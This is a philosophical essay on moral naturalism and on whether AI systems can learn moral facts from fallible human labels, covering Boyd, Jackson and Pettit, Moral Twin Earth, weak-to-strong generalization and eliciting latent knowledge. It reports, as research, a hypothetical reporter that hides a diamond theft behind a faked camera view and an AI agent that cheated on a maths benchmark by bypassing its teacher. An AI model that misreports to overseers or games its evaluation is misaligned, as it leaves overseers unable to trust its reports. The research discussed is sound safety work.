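Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, took science as the model for moral inquiry. Many useful scientific words have no neat definition, and neither does "healthy". Healthy people tend to sleep well, eat well and recover quickly from infections. These go together because each helps maintain the others, but someone can have some of them without the rest. Boyd calls a group of properties that support one another a homeostatic cluster. Such clusters have borderline cases that no further fact would settle. When one species is splitting into two, for example, some populations don't clearly belong to either, and a definition that forced them into one or the other would hide how species evolve.

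Boyd suggests that goodness is a cluster too. People need love and friendship, shared work, art, play, and some control over their own lives. Meeting one of these needs in moderation tends to help meet the others, and things like mutual respect and political democracy help hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or whatever holds them together. Boyd admits that this depends on optimistic claims about human beings. If people's needs mostly conflicted, there would be no such cluster for the word "good" to refer to.

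On Boyd's account, the word "good" names this cluster if causal processes tend over time to make what people say about the good approximately true of the cluster. These processes include recognising easy cases, passing on what has been learned, and deferring to those who know more. Boyd says the cluster then "regulates" the use of the word. A word can be regulated in this way even if people make serious mistakes with it. Before Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had planned the features of plants and animals, but they were still talking about species and learned a great deal about them. Likewise, people who think goodness is obedience to God could be wrong about that but still right about many of the things they call good.

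Something other than human needs often seems to regulate moral language, though. Many people in the sixteenth century accepted the divine right of kings, and the obvious explanation is that the doctrine suited kings. Boyd agrees, but argues that it could help kings only because talk about rights was often connected with what ordinary people needed. In the same way, forged banknotes are useful only where most banknotes are genuine. This is a good answer to someone who thinks moral words are nothing but propaganda, but it doesn't show how much of the moral writing in a training set is propaganda.

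If Boyd is right, the seemingly mysterious link between moral facts and human beliefs has an ordinary explanation. People notice when they are hungry, lonely or humiliated, and Boyd points out that it is unsurprising that we evolved to recognise many of our needs. This gives naturalists a reply to Street, but only if goodness is the cluster Boyd describes.

However, moral knowledge would depend heavily on social experience. Boyd treats political history as a series of unplanned experiments, and thinks people could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only after they had learned from the first limited democracies. The AI that Steiner imagined sending back to the 1700s might therefore have lacked some of the evidence, even with all of humanity's moral intuitions. A system trained on today's text would likewise lack evidence about ways of living that no society has tried.

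An AI system might also learn what is good and not care. Boyd argues that sympathy helps us humans tell how other people are faring and also makes us want them to do well. Someone without sympathy will therefore tend to be callous and a poor judge of what is good. But Boyd allows that a nonhuman system could rely on a powerful theory of human psychology instead of sympathy. It could then understand the facts about goodness and be entirely indifferent to them when choosing what to do.

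### Goodness as whatever fills a role

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) start from "folk morality", the network of beliefs people have about right and wrong. They divide it into three kinds of clause, which a learner could pick up from different sorts of data.

| Part of folk morality | Example | Where a learner could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Input clauses, from non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts | Killing is typically wrong | Scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable |
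| Internal role clauses, from one moral claim to another | Doing what is best is always permissible | Written arguments about ethics |
| Output clauses, from moral beliefs to behaviour | People who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians | Accounts of what people believed and then did |

Moral words get their meaning from their places in this network. Suppose a detective concludes that someone with a key let in a second person, who emptied the safe and gave the first person half the money. The detective can introduce the words "insider" and "burglar" before knowing any names. The burglar is whoever was let in, emptied the safe and shared the money. If only one pair of people fits the story, the words name those two people.

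Jackson and Pettit define moral words in the same way, using a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and David Lewis. Write folk morality as one long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), where M₁ to Mₙ are all its moral terms. Then replace every moral term with a variable, which gives T(x₁, …, xₙ), a sentence with no moral words in it. If "right" was the first term on the list, the definition is:

*An act is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true and the act has x₁.*

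Since there are no moral words after "if and only if", this would explain why two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other respect.

Today's folk morality can't define moral words as it stands, because it contains contradictions. For example, people's first reactions to different versions of the runaway train case often conflict. Jackson and Pettit therefore define moral words by "mature folk morality", the morality people will hold once they have confronted these contradictions and dropped the attitudes that they "rightly realize need to be jettisoned". On this view, if utilitarians persuaded everybody, after careful reflection, that their theory gives acceptable verdicts in every case, there would be no further question of whether the theory was right.

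The word "rightly" seems to be a problem. A very good propaganda campaign could also bring everyone into agreement, but the result presumably wouldn't count as mature. Explaining why not requires saying which changes of mind are improvements, which seems to be the sort of question the definition was supposed to help answer. A learner might make some progress by studying how people criticise one another's changes of mind, since those criticisms are also part of folk morality. But developers can't simply write "mature folk morality" into a program as the target.

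A system that perfectly predicted today's labels would have learned present folk morality, including the parts that people will later give up. To learn the moral facts as Jackson and Pettit understand them, it would have to work out how the whole network will develop. On Boyd's view, by contrast, a community could be deeply wrong about the good throughout its existence, and a learner that paid attention to people's needs could correct it. In *On ethical naturalism and the philosophy of language*, Jackson rejects causal theories of reference as a basis for ethical naturalism and offers the network account in their place.

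### Railton on what machines could learn

Peter Railton, another naturalist, applied some of these ideas to machines in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He thinks developers can't give machines "our" values, because people don't share a single set, but could try to enable a machine to learn "the most justified value system". He doesn't mean that it should sample opinions. Average opinion has changed a great deal in two or three hundred years, partly for the better, and people can criticise it by asking, for instance, whether a rule is impartial and whether it treats similar cases alike.

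A machine could learn these practices of criticism without first settling which moral theory is true. Statisticians disagree about the foundations of their subject, but an engineer can still build a robot that learns about its surroundings reasonably well by the standards of all the main schools. Railton proposes doing the same in ethics by keeping machines within the area where well-supported moral theories overlap.

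Railton finds encouragement in how children learn. Children of three or four will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to, but if the teacher tells them to jab their neighbour with a pencil before speaking, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. Nobody rewards them for refusing, and the teacher may punish them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton argues that what these children know is mostly intuitive, spread across a complicated model of people and situations, and hard to extract as a list of principles. Neural networks gave Railton a plausible picture of how such knowledge might work.

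This seems a sensible plan for questions on which the theories agree. Kantians and utilitarians both think that people shouldn't stab each other with pencils. But moral theories disagree about whether a chicken's interests matter as much as a child's, and asking the machine to be impartial doesn't help until somebody has decided whose interests it should treat impartially. Railton hoped that machines might correct some of our moral views, as they correct our views in medicine. A machine that relied only on what the theories agree on would do this mainly when people failed to live up to standards they already accepted.

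### Moral Twin Earth

The most common objection to Boyd's theory is a thought experiment adapted from one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Even so, it seems that "water" already meant H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids that people there drank and named. So an Earthling who said "Water is H2O" and a Twin Earthling who said "Water isn't H2O" would both have been right, and they wouldn't have been disagreeing.

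Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a moral version in the early 1990s. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains, the people of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" much as we do, to evaluate actions, people and institutions, but a different natural property regulates their use of these words. In *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, Brogaard and Slote (2022) describe a version in which Earthlings judge actions by how much pleasure they produce, while Twin Earthlings follow Kant and think that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A dictator will shoot ten people unless a bystander shoots one of them. Oscar, from Earth, says shooting one is right because it saves the other nine, while Twin-Oscar says it isn't.

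On Boyd's theory, "right" names one property when Oscar uses it and another when Twin-Oscar does. Both could then be correct, like two friends who argue about whether they agreed to meet at the bank when one means a building and the other a riverside. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly not what is happening, since the two seem to disagree about whether to shoot. So the property that regulates the use of "right" can't be all that gives the word its meaning. Horgan and Timmons have used a similar story against Jackson, whose definition also makes the meaning of moral words depend on a community's moral beliefs.

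Suppose developers train two identical models, one on the writings of Earth and the other on the writings of Twin Earth, and ask each whether it is right to shoot the dictator. The Earth model answers "right" and the Twin Earth model answers "not right". Each answer is accurate about the property that "right" names on that model's planet. If the two answers don't contradict each other, a bystander with a gun could consult both models, get two true answers, and still not know whether to shoot.

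Developers who collect labels from two countries face a practical version of the problem. If raters in both countries mean the same thing by "acceptable", at least one group is mistaken wherever they differ, and the developers should try to find out which. If they mean different things, both sets of labels could be accurate, but a model trained on both would be learning an ambiguous word. Developers can't tell which is the case by counting how often the raters disagree.

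Naturalists have replied in several ways. Boyd held that the same human needs regulate moral language in every culture where people engage in moral inquiry. Raters from two countries who give different answers would then be disagreeing about the same thing. Because cultures have different histories and distortions, their conclusions can be too far apart for any shared method to settle, even when there is a right answer. This reply works for humans if Boyd's psychology is correct, but it doesn't cover creatures whose needs are quite unlike ours. Boyd might have to accept that those creatures aren't talking about goodness.

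Other naturalists object to the thought experiment itself. Brogaard and Slote mention critics who think it differs from Putnam's in important ways, deny that Moral Twin Earth is possible, or distrust our intuitions about it.

David Brink moved the story to a single planet, with Oscar educated in a hedonist country and Twin-Oscar in a Kantian one, and changed Boyd's theory to fit. In his version, people use moral words intending to pick out whatever properties matter when they justify their actions and institutions to one another. Oscar and Twin-Oscar share this intention but disagree about which properties matter. The answer depends on what they would say if their beliefs were in "dialectical equilibrium", Brink's version of reflective equilibrium. Brogaard and Slote object that an act is then right just when someone in this ideal state would believe it right, so moral truth depends on belief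 and the theory isn't realist. They add that no human being can reach the ideal state, as Brink admits.

That is a fair criticism of Brink's claim to be a realist, but developers might still like the proposal because it gives both models the same target. They could have the models argue with each other at length to see whether they converge, but convergence might only show that one model was more persuasive.

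Jackson and Pettit are more willing to accept the consequence. They hope that everyone's moral views will eventually converge, but they allow that some apparent disagreements will turn out to be merely verbal if those views don't converge. They add that every theory of moral language faces the question of whether two people mean the same thing. Whatever theory someone holds, she has to find out how Croatians use "moralno dobro" to know whether it means "morally good".

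Both models have learned natural facts, such as which acts produce pleasure and which treat a person as a means. But more writing from either planet won't settle which of these facts, if either, is the fact about rightness.

People who aren't naturalists of this kind see the problem differently. Constructivists would say each model should work out what its community's commitments require. If the requirements are the same for every rational agent, at least one model has made a mistake, but if they vary with the community, both may be right. Expressivists can explain the disagreement most easily, because Oscar is in favour of shooting and Twin-Oscar is against it, whatever properties regulate their words. They would ask whether the models are in favour of anything. A model that produces the word "right" without having any such attitude would be describing Earth's morality, not making a moral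 judgment of its own.

### Whether an outsider could go on to new cases

Boyd and Jackson both assume that good acts have something in common that a learner could find. Almost everyone accepts supervenience, the view that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act exactly like it in every other respect would have to be wrong too.

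Supervenience gives a learner very little to work with, because no two real acts are exactly alike. A book could describe every possible act in complete detail and give each one a verdict chosen by coin toss. It would satisfy supervenience as long as no act appeared twice with different verdicts. But someone who had read half of the book could only guess the verdicts in the other half, as Wolpert's theorem implies.

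Philosophers call a moral word shapeless if the things it applies to share no pattern that anyone could state in non-moral terms. John McDowell argued in 1981 that a moral word might look shapeless to an outsider who doesn't share the concerns behind it, though he claimed only that supervenience leaves this possible. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects examples that philosophers have used to make the idea plausible. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts share without using moral words. People who understand cruelty can still apply the word to new cases, because they see the point of it.

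Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that there has to be a pattern. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* begins with someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her original verdict. Her judgment changes as she gets more information, all of it stated without moral words.

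A simple rule could produce all three verdicts. Under this rule, breaking a promise counts −1, each life saved counts 10, each life lost counts −10, and an act is right if its total is above zero.

| What she knows | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The act broke a promise | −1 | Wrong |
| It also saved one life | −1 + 10 = 9 | Right |
| It also cost five other lives | −1 + 10 − 50 = −41 | Wrong |

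The verdict changes twice while the rule stays the same, so changing verdicts don't show that there is no pattern. But this rule is too simple. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, notes that keeping a promise may not be right at all if the promise was to do something immoral. A man who has promised to help poison his neighbour shouldn't lose even one point for breaking the promise. We could make promises count only when the promised act isn't immoral, but "immoral" is a moral word, so we would have to replace it with a non-moral description. Particularists, who doubt that morality consists of principles, expect such repairs never to end.

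Tsu sets out a more general argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People learn a word like "game" or "right" from a limited number of examples, and can then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the cases have something in common that people have learned to recognize. It might be complicated, such as having feature A or feature B or feature C. If right acts had nothing in common, it would be incredible that we apply the word to them so consistently.

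Jay Garfield replied that people can learn a pattern only if it is fairly short and clear, and that nobody has managed to state one even for "game". Tsu agrees that anyone who believes in a complicated pattern that we can't put into words needs to explain how we learn it. The networks that Buckner discussed provide at least part of that explanation, since they learned to recognise chairs although no programmer had written down what images of chairs have in common. So a pattern can be learned even if it is too long to state.

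Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, appealed to the work of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds more quickly than they identify penguins as birds. This suggests that people learn the features of typical birds rather than a feature that all birds share. Dancy may be right about how people use words, but similarity to a typical case is also a pattern. A program could classify new animals by measuring how similar they are to a robin, without relying on a feature that every bird has.

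Tsu adds the example of jade. People call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", though the two minerals differ in structure and chemical composition. So people can use a word consistently for things that are quite unlike. Saying that all jade is either jadeite or nephrite is trivial, and saying that all wrong acts are either stealing or killing or something else on a list is no more interesting. A learner could still master "jade" easily, because the word covers only two minerals and nobody keeps adding more. Cruelty would be harder to learn if people kept inventing forms of it unlike all the earlier ones.

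On McDowell's view, people know what belongs on such a list because they share a way of life. Tsu describes a grown man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents, which Chinese people would recognise as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they had in common, and still not understand why they were pious. She would then be unlikely to recognise piety in an act that involved no dancing. A language model has one advantage over this foreigner, because it has been trained on a great deal of writing by Chinese people about parents and children.

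### Why shapelessness may matter less than it seems

Väyrynen argues that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't unique to morality. It is hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain. Biologists have a similar difficulty with anatomical structures, which can keep their role in an animal's development even when the genes underlying them change. People don't usually conclude from this that pain or anatomy lies outside nature, or that students can't learn about them.

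So Väyrynen thinks shapelessness could show, at most, that we can't reduce moral properties to properties we can describe in other terms. That would be a serious problem for Jackson, whose definition of "right" is meant to contain no moral words. Boyd could accept it, because he never thought goodness needed a definition in the language of some other science.

Väyrynen also distinguishes two claims. The first is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a non-moral description of cruel acts. The second is that cruel acts share no such description, even one that we could discover only by investigation. The meaning of "water" doesn't include H2O, but chemists found that all water has that composition. Väyrynen points out that only the second claim would threaten a naturalist who thinks that we discover what goodness is, and that the literature contains no direct argument for that claim.

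### What successful prediction would show

Philosophers were already using neural networks in this dispute when the networks were very small. Dancy had suggested that they might help explain how someone could classify cases without relying on principles. Marcello Guarini trained simple recurrent networks to classify moral cases. These networks take in a description piece by piece and keep a trace of what came before. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he used them to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion. He paid particular attention to standards short and simple enough for a person to survey, and treated them as attempts to say in what respects cases resemble one another.

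Today's language models can predict people's verdicts on a much wider range of cases, but this is weaker evidence against shapelessness than it might appear. A story in ordinary English may describe a man as sneering at his brother or betraying a friend. The writer already understood cruelty and loyalty, and by choosing those words did some of the classifying for the model, whereas McDowell's outsider has to classify cases without them.

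A better test would use a model that had never read evaluative words, and descriptions that contained none. Developers would train the model on some kinds of cruelty and test it on very different kinds. If it did well, that would be strong evidence that an outsider can apply the word "cruel" correctly to new cases. The model would itself amount to a very long non-moral condition for applying the word, since it would calculate verdicts from non-moral descriptions. Storing a list of unrelated cases, which a defender of shapelessness could say is all the model had done, wouldn't help it with kinds of cruelty that weren't on the list.

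Even this result wouldn't settle the matter, because shapelessness is a claim about all possible cases and a test covers only some of them. If a pattern held in 49 cases out of 50, a model that had learned only that pattern would score 98 per cent. The score would also measure only agreement with the labels, so part of the pattern might be a pattern in people's mistakes. A low score would be just as hard to interpret, because the model might have had too little data or an unsuitable inductive bias.

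Campolo has proposed a more direct test of naturalism. A "Scientist AI" would learn about the world only by the scientific method, and its designers could leave out human emotions and biases. Researchers would then inspect what it had learned. If they found something like "pain is bad" or "well-being is intrinsically valuable", that would be evidence that we can know moral facts in the same way as other scientific facts. If they found nothing of the kind, or only a summary of what people prefer, naturalism would become less credible. They could then change the design and repeat the experiment.

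An AI that studied human beings would soon learn that they say pain is bad. If it said the same, researchers would have to work out whether it had reached that conclusion itself or was repeating human opinion. They could instead keep it away from moral writing altogether, but then it would have no reason to use the word "bad". On Boyd's theory, it might still discover that human needs support one another and learn which institutions help to meet them. It would then know the facts that make things good without calling them good. A non-naturalist could accept all of these discoveries and still deny that they were about goodness, much as Moore denied that goodness was the same thing as pleasure.

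The experiment could still test the psychology Boyd relies on. If the AI found that meeting some human needs usually makes it harder to meet the others, that would be evidence that Boyd's cluster doesn't exist. Campolo also hopes that, if naturalism is true, a version of this AI that could revise its own goals would come to act on what it had learned about morality. Boyd's naturalism gives no reason to expect this, since it allows that a system could fully understand goodness and still be indifferent to it.

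## When learning from fallible judges leads to the facts

Even if wrong acts share a pattern that a machine could learn, the machine has to learn it from people, who often get moral questions wrong. The machine can still end up closer to the truth than its teachers, but only if something in the data or in the machine separates their mistakes from their correct judgments.

### What a majority gets right

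In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a group's verdict is better than its members' verdicts. Suppose 101 judges each decide whether an act is wrong. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are. If C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of 101, the chance of this is

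*the sum, from k = 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98*

About 61 judges are right on average, so the majority goes wrong only when about ten more than usual make a mistake.

Developers seldom have 101 labels for each scenario, but a learner that treats similar scenarios alike can get much the same benefit from one label each. It may learn as much about promises from a hundred stories about broken promises, each labelled by a different rater, as from one such story labelled by a hundred raters. The scattered mistakes don't fit any simple pattern, so a learner that looks for simple patterns will mostly ignore them.

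Now suppose the judges share a bias that affects one case in ten, and each judge is right only 30 per cent of the time on those cases. The chance that at least 51 judges are right about such a case is roughly 1 in 77,000.

| | Ordinary cases (90%) | Biased cases (10%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often one judge is right | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| How often the majority is right | 98% | Almost never | 88% |
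| Test score of a learner that always predicts the majority | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Test score of a learner that always gives the true answer | 98% | Almost 0% | 88% |

The test uses new cases labelled with the majority's verdict. A learner that predicts the majority perfectly is right 88 per cent of the time, so it is much more reliable than any of the judges who taught it. But it is wrong about nearly all of the biased cases, and its perfect score doesn't show this. A learner that always gave the true answer would score worse, and further training on these labels would make that learner less accurate.

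Adding more judges would make the majority almost certain to be right about ordinary cases, but even more certain to be wrong about biased ones. Judges also disagree less about the biased cases, where about 70 per cent agree on the wrong answer, than about ordinary cases, where about 60 per cent agree on the right one. A developer who threw out the labels with the most disagreement would therefore tend to keep those from biased cases.

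Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that when a learner's predictions depend linearly on the labels, comparing its supervisors with one another reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share. Similarly, if three thermometers read 19, 20 and 21 degrees, the differences between them don't show whether all three readings are shifted up by five degrees. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both worlds. In one world, a student that learns from the first supervisor becomes more accurate than that supervisor, and in the other it becomes less accurate. Even unlimited unlabelled data couldn't show which world the student was in.

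The kind of mistake matters as well as the amount. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two cases. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the larger part of the supervisors' error, and 6 when it can. So a careless rater who often presses the wrong button might be a better teacher than a careful one with a consistent prejudice, because a learner can pick up the prejudice.

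Li and Cai's remedy is a set of clean labels, which have no systematic error. The number of clean labels needed to decide how far to trust each supervisor depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. Mathematicians can get such labels by checking formal proofs. For moral questions, people might use the verdicts they feel surest of, but a shared bias could make them sure of a wrong verdict.

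### Separating values from errors

Perhaps a learner could work out people's mistakes from their behaviour. If a man keeps saying he wants to save money and then buys lottery tickets, we conclude that he is bad at judging probabilities, not that he wants to lose money. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone could never justify this conclusion.

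They describe a person with two functions. The reward function *R* says how much she values each possible outcome or action, and the planner *p* turns those values into behaviour, with all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is then *p*(*R*). An AI system can observe her behaviour but neither function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does. So even if the system could predict everything she would ever do, it couldn't rule out any reward function from her behaviour alone.

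People usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd theories of what a person wants are very simple. In one, she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants at each moment to do exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake.

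A third absurd theory reverses both functions. Let −*R* be the opposite of what she really wants, and let −*p* be a planner that takes in any set of values and acts on their opposite. The two reversals cancel out:

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

On this theory, the man with the lottery tickets wants to be poor but is so bad at pursuing his goals that he acts like someone who wants to be rich. The theory takes only a few more characters to write down than the sensible one. An AI system that accepted it and tried to help him would make him as poor as it could.

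The same problem arises in learning which acts are really wrong. A learner can explain people's verdicts by combining a theory of what is wrong with a theory of how people make mistakes. The simplest combination may be that whatever people call wrong is wrong, but a combination in which they are always mistaken fits every label just as well.

Developers infer what people value from their choices by making assumptions about how people choose. A common assumption, built into the reward models described earlier, is that people choose better options more often and that their mistakes are random. If that is true of the raters, enough choices will reveal what they value. But if they tend to pick longer answers because length looks impressive, the reward model will treat length as something they value.

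Armstrong and Mindermann think that people get around the problem with shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine. Hardly anybody would say these people valued wine more because of their social security numbers. A machine could start with assumptions like these and learn the details from data. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even within one person over time, so somebody has to decide which assumptions to use.

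Critics have objected that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. A "law" that lists every event in the history of the universe would fit the data perfectly, yet we think physicists can use simplicity to find the real laws. The real laws may be the shortest way to generate all those events, and people's real values and biases may likewise be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons to think otherwise, such as how complicated human biases are and how long people have failed to find a simple theory of them, but a complicated theory can still be the shortest one that works.

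This is a good reply to the first two absurd theories but not to the reversed one, which is about as simple as the sensible theory, however simple the sensible theory turns out to be. A pair of minus signs that cancel out in a physicist's equations doesn't matter to her, because her predictions are the same either way. But a system that acts on what it thinks people value will use one of the two functions without the other, so the minus signs won't cancel out.

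### Reporting the truth and reporting what people would say

A learner might have information about a case that the people who label it lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system must in some sense represent the theft, or it couldn't have predicted the picture. The developers want to train it to report such a theft to them.

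They add a part called a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people can easily see what happened. Two quite different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator looks up what the system itself has worked out about the diamond, and puts that into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

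If people label every training case correctly, both reporters give the same answers throughout training. Their answers differ only when the camera fools people. If people make even one mistake in the training labels, the human simulator scores higher in training, because it makes the same mistake. In the example of the 101 judges, the human simulator is the learner that scores 100 per cent and the direct translator is the one that scores 88.

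Developers might also try to favour the translator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since a human simulator seems to use only the video. This was one proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. But a simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible.

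Christiano and colleagues chose facts that people understand well, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A system needs accurate information about the diamond to predict video of the room. Moral facts are harder because a system can predict what people say about slavery without representing whether slavery is wrong, so it may have no moral knowledge to translate.

Some newer methods try to draw out what a model already represents without using human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a program to search for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model could predict each label from all the others and no two contradicted each other. They then trained the model on those labels. This worked as well as training on the correct labels for checking solutions to maths problems and spotting common misconceptions. In another test,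 the model guessed which of two blog posts was written by a man and was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people.

The method finds whatever distinction comes most naturally to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the model did no better than chance at picking it. They expected this, since the model had no way to learn of this preference. Truth may not always be the most natural distinction either.

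Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this by adding distractions. They gave a model two solutions to a maths problem and said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen one. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly all the methods matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When the researchers mixed maths problems with claims about what governments ought to do, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their answers on the politics as on the maths. It would be strange if all those political claims were as easy to settle as school arithmetic, even if some have right answers, as a realist may think.

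*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on human judgments of varying quality, along with information about how good the oversight was. In use, the model tries to meet the standards of an ideal evaluator. A moral version might mark which raters were hurried and which had thought carefully, then ask what a perfectly careful rater would say. This could correct mistakes that people make less often as they take more care. It wouldn't correct a prejudice that the careful raters shared, and it might strengthen that prejudice if they had found clever arguments for it.

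### Students that outdo their teachers

The best-known experiments on learning from unreliable teachers used one AI model to teach another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could one day supervise systems much more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well the larger model could do.

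They measured success by the share of the gap that the student recovered:

*(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)*

For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the larger model could reach 90 per cent, a student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap, and one that reached 75 per cent would recover half of it.

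Across 22 language tasks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for keeping its confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. But students usually recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

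The student could do this because it had already learned a lot about the tasks from its earlier training on text. The labels mostly picked out which of the things it had learned about was wanted, and labels with some mistakes can be enough for that. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. But when the student was far more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell during training, because it had begun to learn the mistakes too.

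Burns and colleagues note two ways in which their experiment was easier than the real problem. The student had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which included answers much better than its teacher's. That training also did little to teach it how a small model makes mistakes, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Both differences matter for morality. A student that does better than a poor teacher by recalling what better writers said hasn't gone beyond what people already know.

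Later work has made it clearer when students improve on their teachers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took hundreds of snapshots of language models at different stages of their training on text. Early snapshots failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability to do so appeared fairly suddenly once a model had learned enough. Yao and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that the student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the teacher's bias. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), using a different approach, similarly concluded that the teacher has to be fairly good and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

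What a model already knows also affects whether it learns sound methods or memorises answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models, which had strong earlier training in mathematics, learned methods that worked on new problems. Llama models also got better scores in training, but they had memorised many of their correct answers, and their written reasoning didn't support those answers.

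A teacher can also mislead a student with a pattern that holds in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a link between knives and wrongdoing in a badly chosen set of stories. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) treats this as a separate source of error from random mistakes. Its theory implies that a student picks up less of the misleading pattern if it represents the relevant features differently from its teacher. This is a little worrying for AI systems trained on human writing, since they may represent groups of people much as their human teachers do.

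Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports the most impressive result. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chatbot answers and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between two small models. Nine AI agents then spent five days inventing and testing their own methods, and recovered 97 per cent. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent on a set of maths problems and 47 per cent on coding problems.

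But the agents could submit their results as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Nobody could provide such scores for disputed moral questions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also describes trying one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. On the maths problems, one agent cheated by ignoring the teacher and telling the student to choose the most common answer, since it was usually right. This again relies on Condorcet's majority, and it would fail wherever most of the answers contained the same mistake.

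### Whether a learner is right only by luck

A learner with true moral beliefs might have them only because it happened to get good data. *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* makes this objection about logic. The same method that taught a model a valid rule could have taught it to infer P from Q and "if P then Q", had it trained on bad reasoning. Menuge concludes that the model is right by accident, like someone who reads the correct time from a broken clock.

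*Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) makes the same objection about morality. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. It soon began posting bigoted messages, and Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson argues that a system with no moral principles of its own will believe whatever its data contains, so any true beliefs it has are true by luck.

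The objection seems to apply to people as well, since they would have got almost everything they learned from others wrong if the others had been wrong. A medical student at a school that taught bloodletting would have come to believe in it, but it doesn't follow that a student at a good school today knows no medicine.

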